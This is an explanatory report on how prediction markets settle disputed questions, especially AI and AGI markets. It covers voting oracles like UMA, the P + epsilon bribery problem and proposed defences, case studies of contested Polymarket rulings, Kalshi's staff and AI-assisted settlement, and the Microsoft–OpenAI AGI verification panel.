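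| Seats on the jury | Majority is right if each juror has a 70% chance of being right | Majority is right if each has a 40% chance | Someone with 20% of the stake gets most of the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 10% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% | 3% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% | 0.4% |

Each good-faith appeal of a correct ruling makes it more likely to stand, provided that a typical juror is more likely than not to get the question right. If most jurors misread the question, appeals make the wrong answer more likely to win. Jurors also read the same news stories, so a jury of 15 may contribute far fewer than 15 independent opinions.

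Because the final ruling determines everyone's pay, the first three jurors do best by predicting how a much larger jury would rule. This discourages eccentric verdicts, but it also gives a juror with unusual knowledge a reason not to use it.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to corrupt votes like these for free, which the computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of in January 2015. Suppose each voter earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The correct answer is no, but a briber wants yes to win. He promises $11 to everyone who votes yes, payable only if no wins.

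| | You vote no | You vote yes, without the bribe | You vote yes, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the promise in place, voting yes pays more in both rows. Even a voter who is certain that the bribe will fail earns an extra dollar by taking it. If everyone reasons this way, yes wins and the briber owes nothing. (The name comes from the size of the promise, which is the normal reward, P, plus a small amount, epsilon.)

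The briber has to convince voters that he would pay. He could do this by locking the most he might owe in a contract that pays out automatically. With 1,001 voters, that is $5,500, which he would owe if 500 of them voted yes and he narrowly lost. Hidden voting doesn't stop him, because voters reveal their votes before anyone is paid.

Buterin thought that voting schemes might still work in practice without being sound in theory. Bitcoin relies on a game with the same weakness, and it has survived, perhaps because enough of the people whose computers maintain it are honest to make an attacker doubt that he would succeed.

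### Defences against the bribe

One proposal would let each round of voting decide who earned a reward in the previous round, so a briber would have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin found this fragile, because if voters expect the briber to buy one distant round outright, they have reason to cooperate with him in every round before it.

Paul Sztorc, who designed Truthcoin, would require large deposits from voters and take a larger share of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is, up to all of them when it is nearly 50–50. If each deposit is $1,000, the briber has to promise each voter more than $1,010, and with 1,001 voters he needs about $505,000 to make the promise credible. He still pays nothing if he succeeds, but far fewer people could attempt it.

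UMA's penalty is much weaker. In the earlier example, the voter with $10,000 staked gives up $12.50 by voting against the majority, so a promise of $13 would more than make up for it. UMA's main deterrent is that tokens take a week to withdraw, and it expects their price to fall sharply if voters confirm a falsehood. That should worry large holders. But the price falls for all holders, however they voted, so a small holder who doesn't expect to change the result has no reason to refuse the $13.

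Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 501 of them vote no and 500 vote yes, the correct answer wins and the 500 collect their bribes. But that split is hard to maintain. If a few more people vote no to be safe, each of them can earn an extra dollar by switching to yes, and if enough of them switch, yes wins.

Buterin's preferred defence relies on people outside the vote. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) observed that a program counting votes cannot distinguish an honest 80% majority from one that a briber has bought, although anyone who checks the facts can. He therefore suggested splitting the system into rival versions when voters disagree, as Augur does after its largest disputes, and letting users choose which version to trust. A program that cannot make this choice can follow the version whose token has the higher price.

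Splitting over every disagreement would exhaust users, so Buterin added an alarm. With a normal reward of $10:

1. The system freezes voters' deposits for an hour after each vote.
2. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can deposit $500 to split the system in two.
3. In the version that keeps the original result, she loses the $500. In the version that reverses it, she makes a $500 profit at the expense of the voters who were wrong.
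4. In each version, voters who backed its answer earn $50 and the others lose $100.

If users then abandon the false version, the bribe stops working and voting for the truth becomes the only equilibrium. Voters who made "yes" win would collect no bribe, because the briber pays only when "no" wins, and they would each lose $100 in the surviving version.

The argument holds only if users can recognise the false version. Buterin's example is a vote that the temperature in San Francisco is 4 billion degrees. If the voters had split over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, Greg Brockman's supporters might keep using one version and his critics the other, and both tokens could hold their value indefinitely.

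### Matching the stake to the prize

In 2026, a team unconnected with surrogate scoring proposed setting the voters' possible losses separately for each market. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, object that under UMA and Augur the winning vote is correct by definition, so nobody can appeal to the facts if an attacker controls it. A fall in the token's price bears no relation to what the attacker gained from a particular market, and it doesn't compensate the traders who lost. Their protocol adds a second reviewer:

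1. Someone proposes an answer with a deposit. If nobody challenges it, it stands.
2. If somebody does, the protocol estimates how much anyone could gain from a false result. It can base this on the market's open interest, the total value of positions still waiting for an answer.
3. The protocol announces a reward, and voters commit stake to the market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.
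4. Voters check the evidence and vote, and the market pays out as soon as the result is certain.
5. The winning voters' stake stays locked for a review period, during which anyone can put down a deposit and appeal to the second reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, voters who backed it lose their stake, which goes toward compensating traders. The payout itself stands.

If G is the possible gain and t is the share of votes needed to decide the result, the required stake is

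R = G / t.

If an attacker can gain $5 million by controlling a vote, and control takes 65% of the money committed, voters must commit about $7.7 million in total. The attacker then has to risk $5 million to win $5 million. If voters committed only $5 million, the attacker could win the same amount by risking $3.25 million.

### When the same stake backs several markets

The protocol lets voters commit the same money to more than one market, which creates a danger. Suppose voters with $8 million commit all of it to each of two markets like the one above. Each market has more than the $7.7 million it needs, but an attacker who holds $5.2 million of that $8 million controls both votes and can gain $10 million.

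Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their commitments, and require that no voter's shares add up to more than her total stake. A voter with $2 million of the $8 million is responsible for a quarter of each requirement, or $3.85 million in all, so the protocol has to postpone one of the markets. If the voters had $16 million between them, she would be responsible for an eighth of each, or $1.92 million in all, and both votes could go ahead. Reusing stake makes commitments more flexible, but it can't secure markets whose combined requirements exceed the voters' total stake.

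Theorem 4.5 states that if every market has enough stake and every voter meets this condition, no group of voters can profit from any combination of false results. The proof divides the attackers' gains among them and compares each share with what that attacker would lose.

Suppose voters have committed W to a market and the attackers use A of it to force a false result. An attacker who contributed a receives a share of the gain equal to G × a/A. The attackers need at least tW to control the vote, so her share is at most

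(G/t) × a/W = R × a/W.

Since W is at least R, this is at most a, the stake she used in that market. Across all the markets, her shares add up to at most her part of their requirements, which the second condition limits to her total stake. She therefore can't gain more than the reviewer would take from her. The same is true of every other attacker, so the group can't profit overall.

The guarantee covers only gains up to G. A laboratory could be willing to lose $5 million to get a favourable ruling for its publicity value, which open interest does not measure.

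### Paying voters to check the evidence

The stake requirement works only if people commit stake, so the protocol also has to pay them for their time. It offers a fixed pool for each market and divides it in proportion to stake. Checking the evidence takes a small holder as long as a large one, so large holders are much cheaper to attract. Suppose a market needs $7.7 million and checking costs each voter $4 worth of time. Eight voters with $1 million each will take part for a pool of $32. If there are only seven of them and voters with $50,000 each supply the rest, each small voter gets 1/154 of the pool, so the pool has to be $616.

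Even for a single market, deciding whether a given pool can attract enough stake is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Liu and colleagues use a simpler procedure that considers voters in order of cost per dollar of stake and adds each one whose share would cover her costs. They proved that no selected voter would want to leave and no skipped voter would want to join.

They tested the procedure on 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions from before June 2026, using each market's open interest and UMA voters' actual stakes at the time. They had no data on the cost of checking evidence, so they simulated it 1,000 times for each market in three scenarios.

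| Scenario | Average cost per voter | Pool that is enough for 99% of markets |
|---|---|---|
| Light checking with AI help | $0.20 | About $20 |
| About 5 minutes of human work | $1 | About $120 |
| About 20 minutes of human work | $4 | About $480 |

One forfeited $750 deposit would cover any of these. But the figures exclude 24 markets in which the required stake was more than UMA's voters held in total. The pools are also small partly because one or a few large holders could often supply enough stake to decide the outcome.

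The model's cost assumptions fit simple disputes better than hard ones. More than half of UMA's past votes found only that somebody had proposed an answer too early, which a voter can check in minutes. If a dispute about a laboratory's research took ten hours to investigate at the same $12 an hour, the cost per voter would be 30 times that of the most expensive scenario, and the pool at the 99% mark would rise to about $14,000. The model also assumes that every voter investigates the dispute, but a voter could instead guess how the others will vote.

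### A correct answer and an honest reviewer

Theorem 4.5 assumes that each market has a well-defined correct outcome and that somebody appeals every manipulated result to a reviewer who judges it correctly. Both assumptions are hard to defend for AI questions. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their results, because a penalty for departing from the correct answer makes no sense when no correct answer exists. Ambiguous markets can be very large. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

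A market on whether AGI exists would be at least as ambiguous. As in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, voters who checked the evidence carefully would still have to choose a definition, and so would the reviewer.

Honest voters could then lose their stake. Suppose they have committed $7.7 million and think there is a 5% chance that the reviewer will define AGI differently from them. Their expected loss is about $385,000, so they have no reason to take part unless the pool covers that amount. With a pool of a few hundred dollars, they would stay away and the vote would not happen.

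According to Nechepurenko, UMA voters can return "unknown" in unclear cases, which pays 50 cents on every contract, Yes or No. This is a reasonable way to divide the money, but it makes the price harder to interpret. A Yes contract is worth 45 cents if traders think there is a 30% chance that voters will say yes and a 30% chance that they will say "unknown". It is also worth 45 cents if traders put the chance of yes at 45% and rule out "unknown".

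An honest reviewer is just as hard to find. Most people who can judge whether AI systems do most of a laboratory's research either work at such a laboratory, own shares in one, or have publicly taken a side. A biased reviewer would do more damage under this protocol than under an ordinary vote, because the reviewer could take the stakes of voters who answered honestly. Voters who expected this would vote for the answer they thought the reviewer preferred.

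Liu and colleagues expect appeals to be rare, which is plausible when the facts are clear and the losing side knows it would lose again. In an AGI market, the losers would sincerely believe they were right, and they could be compensated if their appeal succeeded. Most of these disputes would probably reach the reviewer, whose definition of AGI would determine who lost their stake.

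## How voted resolution has worked on Polymarket and other platforms

Polymarket has settled more than 150,000 questions through UMA. The procedure runs on a public blockchain, so researchers can count every proposal and dispute. Most of the answers drew few objections. Serious problems arose in only a few markets, including some of the site's largest, usually because people disagreed about what the rules meant.

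### How often anyone objects

Nechepurenko reconstructed the record up to 30 November 2025. By then, Polymarket had set up 185,550 questions. Proposers had submitted 159,447 answers, and other users had disputed 1,604 of them, or 1.0%. UMA says 0.2% of requests go to a vote, but that figure covers all its customers. On Polymarket, a first dispute normally only resets the question, and a vote can decide the market if someone then disputes the replacement answer. Only 253 of the disputes were against replacement answers, or about 0.2% of all proposals.

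Disputes also delay settlement. An undisputed answer typically took effect within ten minutes of the end of the dispute window. When somebody disputed a replacement answer, the median wait for settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version of Polymarket's contract.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used Polymarket's data service instead of the blockchain. On 27 October 2025 it listed 140,582 events, of which users had disputed 558, or 0.4%. Traders had exchanged $972 million in the disputed markets, about a quarter of it in a single market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The count of 558 is far below Nechepurenko's 1,604. Repeat disputes and an extra month explain part of the gap, but Polymarket's data service probably also fails to label many disputes.

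The number of disputes has since grown. Yellow's *Did Polymarket Get It Wrong?* (2026) reported more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by June, already more than in all of 2025. The number of questions is also growing quickly, so the increase in disputes doesn't show that answers have become less reliable. Proposals through Polymarket's newest contract nearly doubled from 14,036 in October 2025 to 27,378 in November.

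### What the disputes are about

Most disputes have one of three causes. Someone proposes an answer before the question is ready to resolve, someone gets a fact wrong, or people agree on the facts and disagree about what the rules mean. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by what the voters decided:

| Decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to answer | 1,792 | 53.9% |
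| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

Premature proposals are the most common cause of disputes and the least serious. A proposer who names the winner before a match ends may well turn out to be right, and voters only have to check whether the match was over when the proposal was made.

Voters rarely declare a question unanswerable. Only 4% of the 1,531 votes that didn't end in "too early" ended in "unknown". These figures don't separate errors of fact from disputes over meaning, because both usually end in Yes or No.

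Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed markets that Wen and colleagues found, politics 20.4% and cryptocurrency 16.7%. A football score is easy to look up, so many of the sports disputes probably arose from early proposals or mistakes. Political questions are harder to settle. Rahman and colleagues list several hard cases from Polymarket, such as whether enforcing a law against TikTok amounts to banning it, and whether finding debris from the *Titan* submersible counts as finding the vessel. Another market was on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would be *Time*'s person of the year for 2022, and the magazine named both him and "the spirit of Ukraine".

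Rahman and colleagues treat questions without a neutral source as a separate problem. After an American strike on Iran's nuclear facility at Fordow, traders had to settle whether the strike had destroyed it. The two governments gave different accounts, and neither let an independent party inspect the site. Voters would have had to guess even if the market's rule had been perfectly worded.

Better drafting would prevent some disputes, but it is hard to tell in advance which questions need it. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 markets that users went on to dispute and 549 that they did not. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted them with 57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world rather than from the wording. The test can't really support that, because it mixed all kinds of dispute together.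 Some disputes arise because someone proposed an answer too early, which can happen even when the rules are clear, so no model could have spotted them by reading the rules.

### Clarifications after trading has begun

If a rule turns out to be unclear, Polymarket can add a note to the question. According to its documentation, the note should not change the question's basic intent. Anyone can post an update to the blockchain, but only updates from the question's creator carry authority, and on Polymarket the creator is normally the company.

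Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from creators, covering 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total. The table shows when they arrived. The counts add up to 1,711 because a clarification can apply to more than one round of the same question.

| When the clarification arrived | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question reached UMA | 58 | 3.4% |
| After that, but before anyone proposed an answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
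| After the first proposal, before any dispute or deadline | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before a replacement proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After a replacement proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After UMA had settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

Most clarifications therefore came while people could trade but before anyone had claimed to know the answer. Clarifying a rule at that stage is better than waiting for a dispute, though it can still hurt traders who read the original rule differently or miss the note. Rahman and colleagues describe ways to limit the harm, such as announcing that a note is coming, always publishing at the same hour, and cancelling traders' standing orders before publishing.

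The 9% of notes that Polymarket posted after a reset are more troubling, because by then two users have put money behind opposite answers and a note works much like a ruling. Token holders can read it before they vote, and anyone who expects the others to follow it has reason to follow it too.

### From open proposals to approved proposers

In August 2025, Polymarket began moving new questions to a version of UMA's contract that can restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. UMA's documentation sets out criteria for joining the list. In more than half of all votes, the only finding is that somebody proposed too early, which is a good reason to restrict who can propose.

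Users disputed 0.3% of proposals under the new contract up to November 2025, compared with 2.6% and 0.8% under the two versions before it. The list may have caused the drop, but the versions handled different questions at different times, and the newer questions may simply have been easier. The blockchain also doesn't show whether the restriction was switched on for any of the 61,595 requests under the new contract.

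Proposing had become a business for a few specialists. In September 2025, a single address submitted 66% of the 13,707 proposals under the new contract, and five addresses submitted 85%. By November, the shares had fallen to 45% and 71%. Disputing was more widely spread, with 39 addresses responsible for November's 64 disputes and the most active one for eight. (One person can control several addresses, so the real concentration may be higher.)

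Nechepurenko also reports that in each month from September to November, more than 99.7% of the first proposals he could check matched the final answer. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final answer.

Someone therefore has to notice a mistake for it to be disputed. In November, proposers submitted about 38 answers an hour under the new contract. With a two-hour window, about 76 answers would have been open to check at any moment. Approved proposers probably make fewer careless errors, but their answers still need checking.

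The change weakens the claim that nobody is in charge. Rahman and colleagues call a prediction market decentralized if at least one of its main operations is open to everyone, and Polymarket still meets that definition. But the company chooses the questions, can clarify them after trading has begun, and uses a contract that can limit who answers them. An outsider's main power is to dispute an answer, which sends the question to UMA's token holders.

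Administrators have rarely intervened directly, at least through the contract's own functions. Nechepurenko counted ten administrative actions and 17 pauses or flags up to November 2025.

### A few wallets hold most of the votes

Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held more than 65%. The owners of those 13 wallets could therefore together reach UMA's 65% threshold and settle any dispute, and the owners of the top five could together block any result.

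Bloomberg reached a similar figure, finding that nine wallets held more than half of the voting tokens, according to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. A wallet isn't necessarily one person. Someone who splits tokens among several wallets has more power than these figures suggest, while a wallet that holds tokens for many people may not vote as a single owner would. Outsiders can't tell which is more common because voters don't have to reveal who they are. Voters also don't have to disclose whether they have a stake in the result.

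### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading totaled about $7 million. Someone proposed resolving the market to Yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Another user disputed the proposal, but UMA's process still resolved the market to Yes.

Liu and colleagues use this as their main example of a failed settlement, because public evidence showed that the question wasn't yet ready to resolve. The correct ruling was "too early", which is a routine outcome. According to a news report they cite, Polymarket, which relies on UMA to settle its questions, blamed a large UMA holder for an "unprecedented" governance attack.

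Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of a danger Buterin had foreseen, in which smaller voters follow a large holder who openly backs a false answer.

### Zelensky's suit

Traders in this market bet on whether Zelensky would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called the outfit a suit. Others objected that he wore no tie and that the jacket and trousers didn't look like a matching set, although Rahman and colleagues describe the trousers as matching. News outlets also disagreed on whether to call it a suit.

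In Polymarket's market on Zelenskyy's suit, users proposed both Yes and No, and others disputed both. According to Particle.news' *Polymarket Confirms ‘No’ Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats*, the market first showed Yes, UMA overturned that on 1 July, and No became final on 8 July. More than $237 million depended on the outcome. Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulation and threatened legal action. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the accusation. Particle.news also reports that a review of the dispute procedures was announced.

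Lambur may well be right. Everyone had seen the same photographs, and an honest voter could have chosen either answer. But for that reason, nobody can use the photographs to show that the voters were honest. Polymarket's question writers seem to have learned to define terms more carefully. A later market on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale

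Strategy, a company that held about 843,000 bitcoin, had long promised never to sell any. Traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June it reported to the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May.

Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone proposed No before traders noticed the filing, and that the answer was No again after a dispute. Some UMA holders argued on Discord that the news had come after the deadline. In the final vote, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026).

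Nobody denied that the sale had happened before the deadline. The voters' reading makes sense only if the rules required the evidence, as well as the sale, to exist by then. On an ordinary reading of the question, the Yes side had the better case, and many people had bet on that reading. Yellow mentions one holder who claimed to have lost about $500,000, and another who had paid about $35,000 for nearly 50,000 Yes contracts. That is roughly 70 cents each, which implies about a 70% chance of Yes.

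Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued over the market's resolution. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports that they filed in New York's state supreme court on 3 July 2026, against Polymarket, its holding companies and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan. They point out that the market's rules named Strategy's regulatory filings as the resolution source, and that the filing disclosed the sale. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The claims were still allegations when The Block covered the case on 7 July.

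The case raises the question of whether a Polymarket contract promises payment when an event happens or when UMA's voters say that it happened. Under the second reading, a wrong vote is one of the risks of trading rather than a broken promise. Polymarket might prefer that reading, but it can't easily say that later votes are beyond its control, because it overruled one in 2024. UMA's voters had decided that Trump's son Barron had no ties to a cryptocurrency called DJT.

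### The Iran peace deal

This dispute, in June 2026, was one of the largest in Polymarket's history. Traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, including 15 June. Under the rules, a deal had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently stop, or otherwise signal a lasting end to them. A temporary ceasefire didn't count. The deal also needed an official signing or clear public confirmation from both governments.

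On the weekend before the deadline, the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* explains why traders on both sides thought they had won. The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but it also committed the parties to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Supporters of Yes pointed to statements from both governments that the deal was complete. Critics replied that the deal was not formally signed until 17 June, two days after the deadline.

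While the vote was still open, Trump was asked about the memorandum and said that if he didn't like it, the United States would go back to bombing. By then, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Yes became the final answer, and the market paid out on permanent peace. Within weeks, the two sides had resumed attacks on each other.

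That alone doesn't make the ruling wrong, since countries often break agreements they have called permanent. The 60-day clause is a better argument for No, and the question was close if judged only on its wording.

The traders in both markets were bitterly divided, so votes of 98.6% and 99% are not proof that the answers were obvious. A voter who privately disagrees with the large holders has good reason to vote with them once the public debate has made their position clear.

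Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and concluded that seven participants had effectively decided the result. By his count, the largest holder had 16.7% of the voting power, the top five had 41.7% and the top seven had 50.3%, and all seven voted Yes. Yes could not have won without them, but they fell short of the 65% needed to pass it alone. Agniyahu had an interest in finding a scandal, but his figures are close to those from Rahman and colleagues and from Bloomberg.

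NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) puts the number of voters at 565 and describes a more direct conflict of interest. At least three wallets had bet on Yes in the market and then voted Yes in the dispute, which UMA's rules allow. These wallets might have changed the result if they were among the top seven, but not if they were small.

Trading also stays open during a dispute, so people can bet on how the voters will rule. The reported volume for the 15 June deadline was $66 million when the dispute began, more than $120 million two days later, and $177 million by the end. If these figures are comparable, more than 60% of the trading came after someone had challenged the answer. Total volume across all deadlines rose from the $345 million reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) to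 about $479 million. By this stage, the price was mostly a forecast of how a few token holders would vote, and some of those holders may have been trading too.

Polymarket didn't respond to CTech's request for comment. The losing traders said Polymarket had ignored their repeated complaints, and that they also planned to go to court.

### Augur and Kleros

Augur gave up control over the questions as well, letting any user open a market without review. Rahman and colleagues note that this allows markets on topics too obscure for a company to offer, but also invites badly worded and duplicate ones. In 2018, users opened "assassination markets" on whether particular people would die. Predictions.Global, a website that listed Augur's markets, removed the assassination markets, but they remained on the blockchain, where anyone could still trade in them.

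Augur moved partly away from voting with a later version, Augur Turbo, which took its results from a network of reporters who supply regularly updated figures such as sports scores and prices. This is closer to naming a resolution source than to holding a vote, and it works only for questions that such figures can settle.

Kleros has seen heavier use. Rahman and colleagues say that systems such as UMA's and Kleros's have settled billions of dollars, but that combined total doesn't show how much of the money Kleros handled or how often the losing side had a good case. Rahman and colleagues also point out that Polymarket could replace UMA with Kleros fairly easily, because its oracle is a separate module. Kleros's random juries would make it harder for the largest token holders to decide every case, at least in the early rounds, but they would not have made the words "suit" or "permanent" any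 clearer.

### Which kind of dispute AI questions produce

How well voted resolution works depends on how the question writer has dealt with the difficult words. Markets on Arena's leaderboard should mostly produce premature proposals and errors of fact, such as proposing an answer before the noon check or reading the table with style control switched on. Voters can correct either mistake by opening the page and reading the rule, and UMA has a good record on disputes like that.

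A wrong answer is more likely to go unchallenged in a small AI market, such as the $10,000 one on the best AI company at the end of 2026. A trader with $200 at stake has little reason to put down a $750 deposit to dispute it, and few other people will be watching. A low dispute rate is therefore weaker evidence of correct answers in these markets than in markets on an election or a cup final.

Markets on announcements and releases are more likely to produce disputes over meaning. If a company released a model only to selected customers, traders would argue about whether that was a release. The market on OpenAI announcing AGI has the same problem as the suit market, since everyone can read Greg Brockman's remarks and the only dispute is whether they count as an announcement. UMA's voters would almost certainly give a definite answer, probably by a huge majority, but that answer would tell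 forecasters very little about AI.

The problem in the Strategy ruling can arise with any AI question that has a deadline. Suppose AI systems are doing most of the research at a leading laboratory by December 2028, and the laboratory says so in February 2029. If voters treat the deadline as they did in June 2026, the running example resolves to No. A forecaster who correctly predicted the change would lose to one who expected the laboratory to announce it after the deadline. The question writer can prevent this by stating whether evidence that appears after the deadline counts, and for how long.

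Wording can't help if the laboratory never publishes its records. As with Fordow, an interested party then controls access to the only evidence. Rahman and colleagues recommend avoiding such questions or adding an "unverified" outcome. The extra outcome would at least spare voters from guessing. But if traders expected the laboratory to keep its records closed, they would put most of their money on "unverified", and the price of Yes would mainly reflect the chance that the laboratory opens its records.

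## Appointing a judge: companies, expert panels and AI models

A vote produces an answer but no reasons. After UMA's ruling on Strategy's bitcoin sale, traders in the next market with a deadline still couldn't tell whether late evidence would count, which a judge could have explained in one sentence.

A judge can also explain what a word means before anyone needs a ruling on it. In the running example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will do most of a laboratory's research by hours worked, but only a 20% chance that they will contribute most of the ideas. If she thinks either meaning is equally likely to prevail, she reports 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. A colleague who is sure that hours will count, and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will do most of the research by that measure, also reports 40%. Once a judge announces that hours count, her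 forecast rises to 60% while her colleague's stays at 40%, which shows that they disagree about the technology.

A small appointed panel may also see more evidence. A laboratory that would never publish its records might show them to three people who had signed a confidentiality agreement, but it could not make that arrangement with several hundred anonymous token holders.

The drawback is that the resolution then depends on who the judge is. Platforms have tried using their own employees as judges, two AI companies agreed on a panel of experts, and researchers have begun testing AI models.

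### How Kalshi settles a market

Kalshi's staff decide its markets themselves. The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* describes the process as of June 2026:

1. One employee enters an outcome.
2. A second employee makes an independent determination.
3. Harrison, an AI agent that Kalshi built on Anthropic's model Claude, checks whether both match its own suggested answer.
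4. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, go through a further review, which can include the chief regulatory officer.

Kalshi also tries to catch unclear wording before trading starts. It has more than 500 templates for possible markets, and Harrison looks for ambiguities in new drafts. After two employees prepare a market, Kalshi waits an hour or two before opening it and offers a bounty to users who find flaws.

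Kalshi can read its rules very literally. Traders had bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as No. The ruling is useful to anyone trading on Kalshi's AGI markets, because the platform might well be as literal there and distinguish Greg Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI had reached AGI from an announcement by the company.

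### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

The rapper Cardi B appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl in February 2026. She briefly danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, without a microphone. Traders had bet on whether she would "perform". Kalshi's market about the show's performers had more than $47.3 million in volume, and a similar Polymarket contract had over $10 million. The law firm Steptoe compared what the two platforms did.

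Polymarket counted appearing live and in person as a performance and paid Yes. Kalshi's stricter rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". This seems to favour No, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi invoked a rule that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities its rules don't address, froze trading and settled at the last traded price. Each No contract paid 74 cents and each Yes contract 26 cents.

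This is the closing-price rule from self-resolving markets, applied after the fact. As a way to divide the money, it has one advantage over paying 50 cents to each side. Suppose traders know there is a chance c that Kalshi will settle at the last price, π, and that otherwise the chance of a Yes ruling is q. A Yes contract is then worth

(1 − c)q + cπ.

The expected payout equals the price only when π = q, so a possible settlement at the market price need not distort that price, whereas a possible payment of 50 cents pulls it toward 50 cents. But it reduces the reward for correcting a wrong price. A trader who thinks a 26-cent contract is worth 50 cents normally expects to make 24 cents. If there is a 30% chance of settlement at 26 cents, she expects to make about 17. A trader with a large position also has a reason to push the price just before Kalshi freezes the market.

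The settlement was much less satisfactory as a ruling. Kalshi used its discretion to avoid deciding whether mouthing lyrics without a microphone counts as singing, so traders did not learn what to expect next time. If the final price formed after the show, it was largely a forecast of the decision that Kalshi then declined to make.

The dispute also showed the limits of Kalshi's accountability. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and sought about $3,700. The commission distanced itself from the case and emphasised that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks. Steptoe advises platforms to define terms more precisely and limit their own discretion, both of which would help traders. It also recommends clauses that require individual arbitration and rule out class actions. Those would protect the platform but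 make it harder for traders to challenge a bad ruling, although traders would at least know whom to challenge.

Kalshi has business ties to the AI companies it lists markets on. In July 2026, ChatGPT began displaying Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). This was OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. The deal is unlikely to decide an AGI ruling, but Kalshi would be ruling on a commercial partner, and the rules of its OpenAI market already name OpenAI as the source.

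### The panel that was to verify AGI

The most prominent plan for an independent judge of AGI came from Microsoft and OpenAI, which both had money at stake. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and some of its rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces several attempts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies had privately agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

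A profit test is easier to check, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A company could pass it by selling a moderately capable system to a billion people, or fail it with a highly capable system that competitors quickly copied.

In October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, they changed the terms again in an agreement that OpenAI (2026) presented as a simplification. The table compares the published terms.

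| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |
| Access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Microsoft keeps exclusive rights to the programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any provider |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |

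The October agreement also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first.

This design was good in some ways. OpenAI stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had arrived and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to find weaknesses in the other's case. A panel that hears two well-funded opponents learns more than one that hears only the company making the claim. But the announcement didn't say who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but couldn't rule that AGI had arrived if OpenAI didn't declare it.

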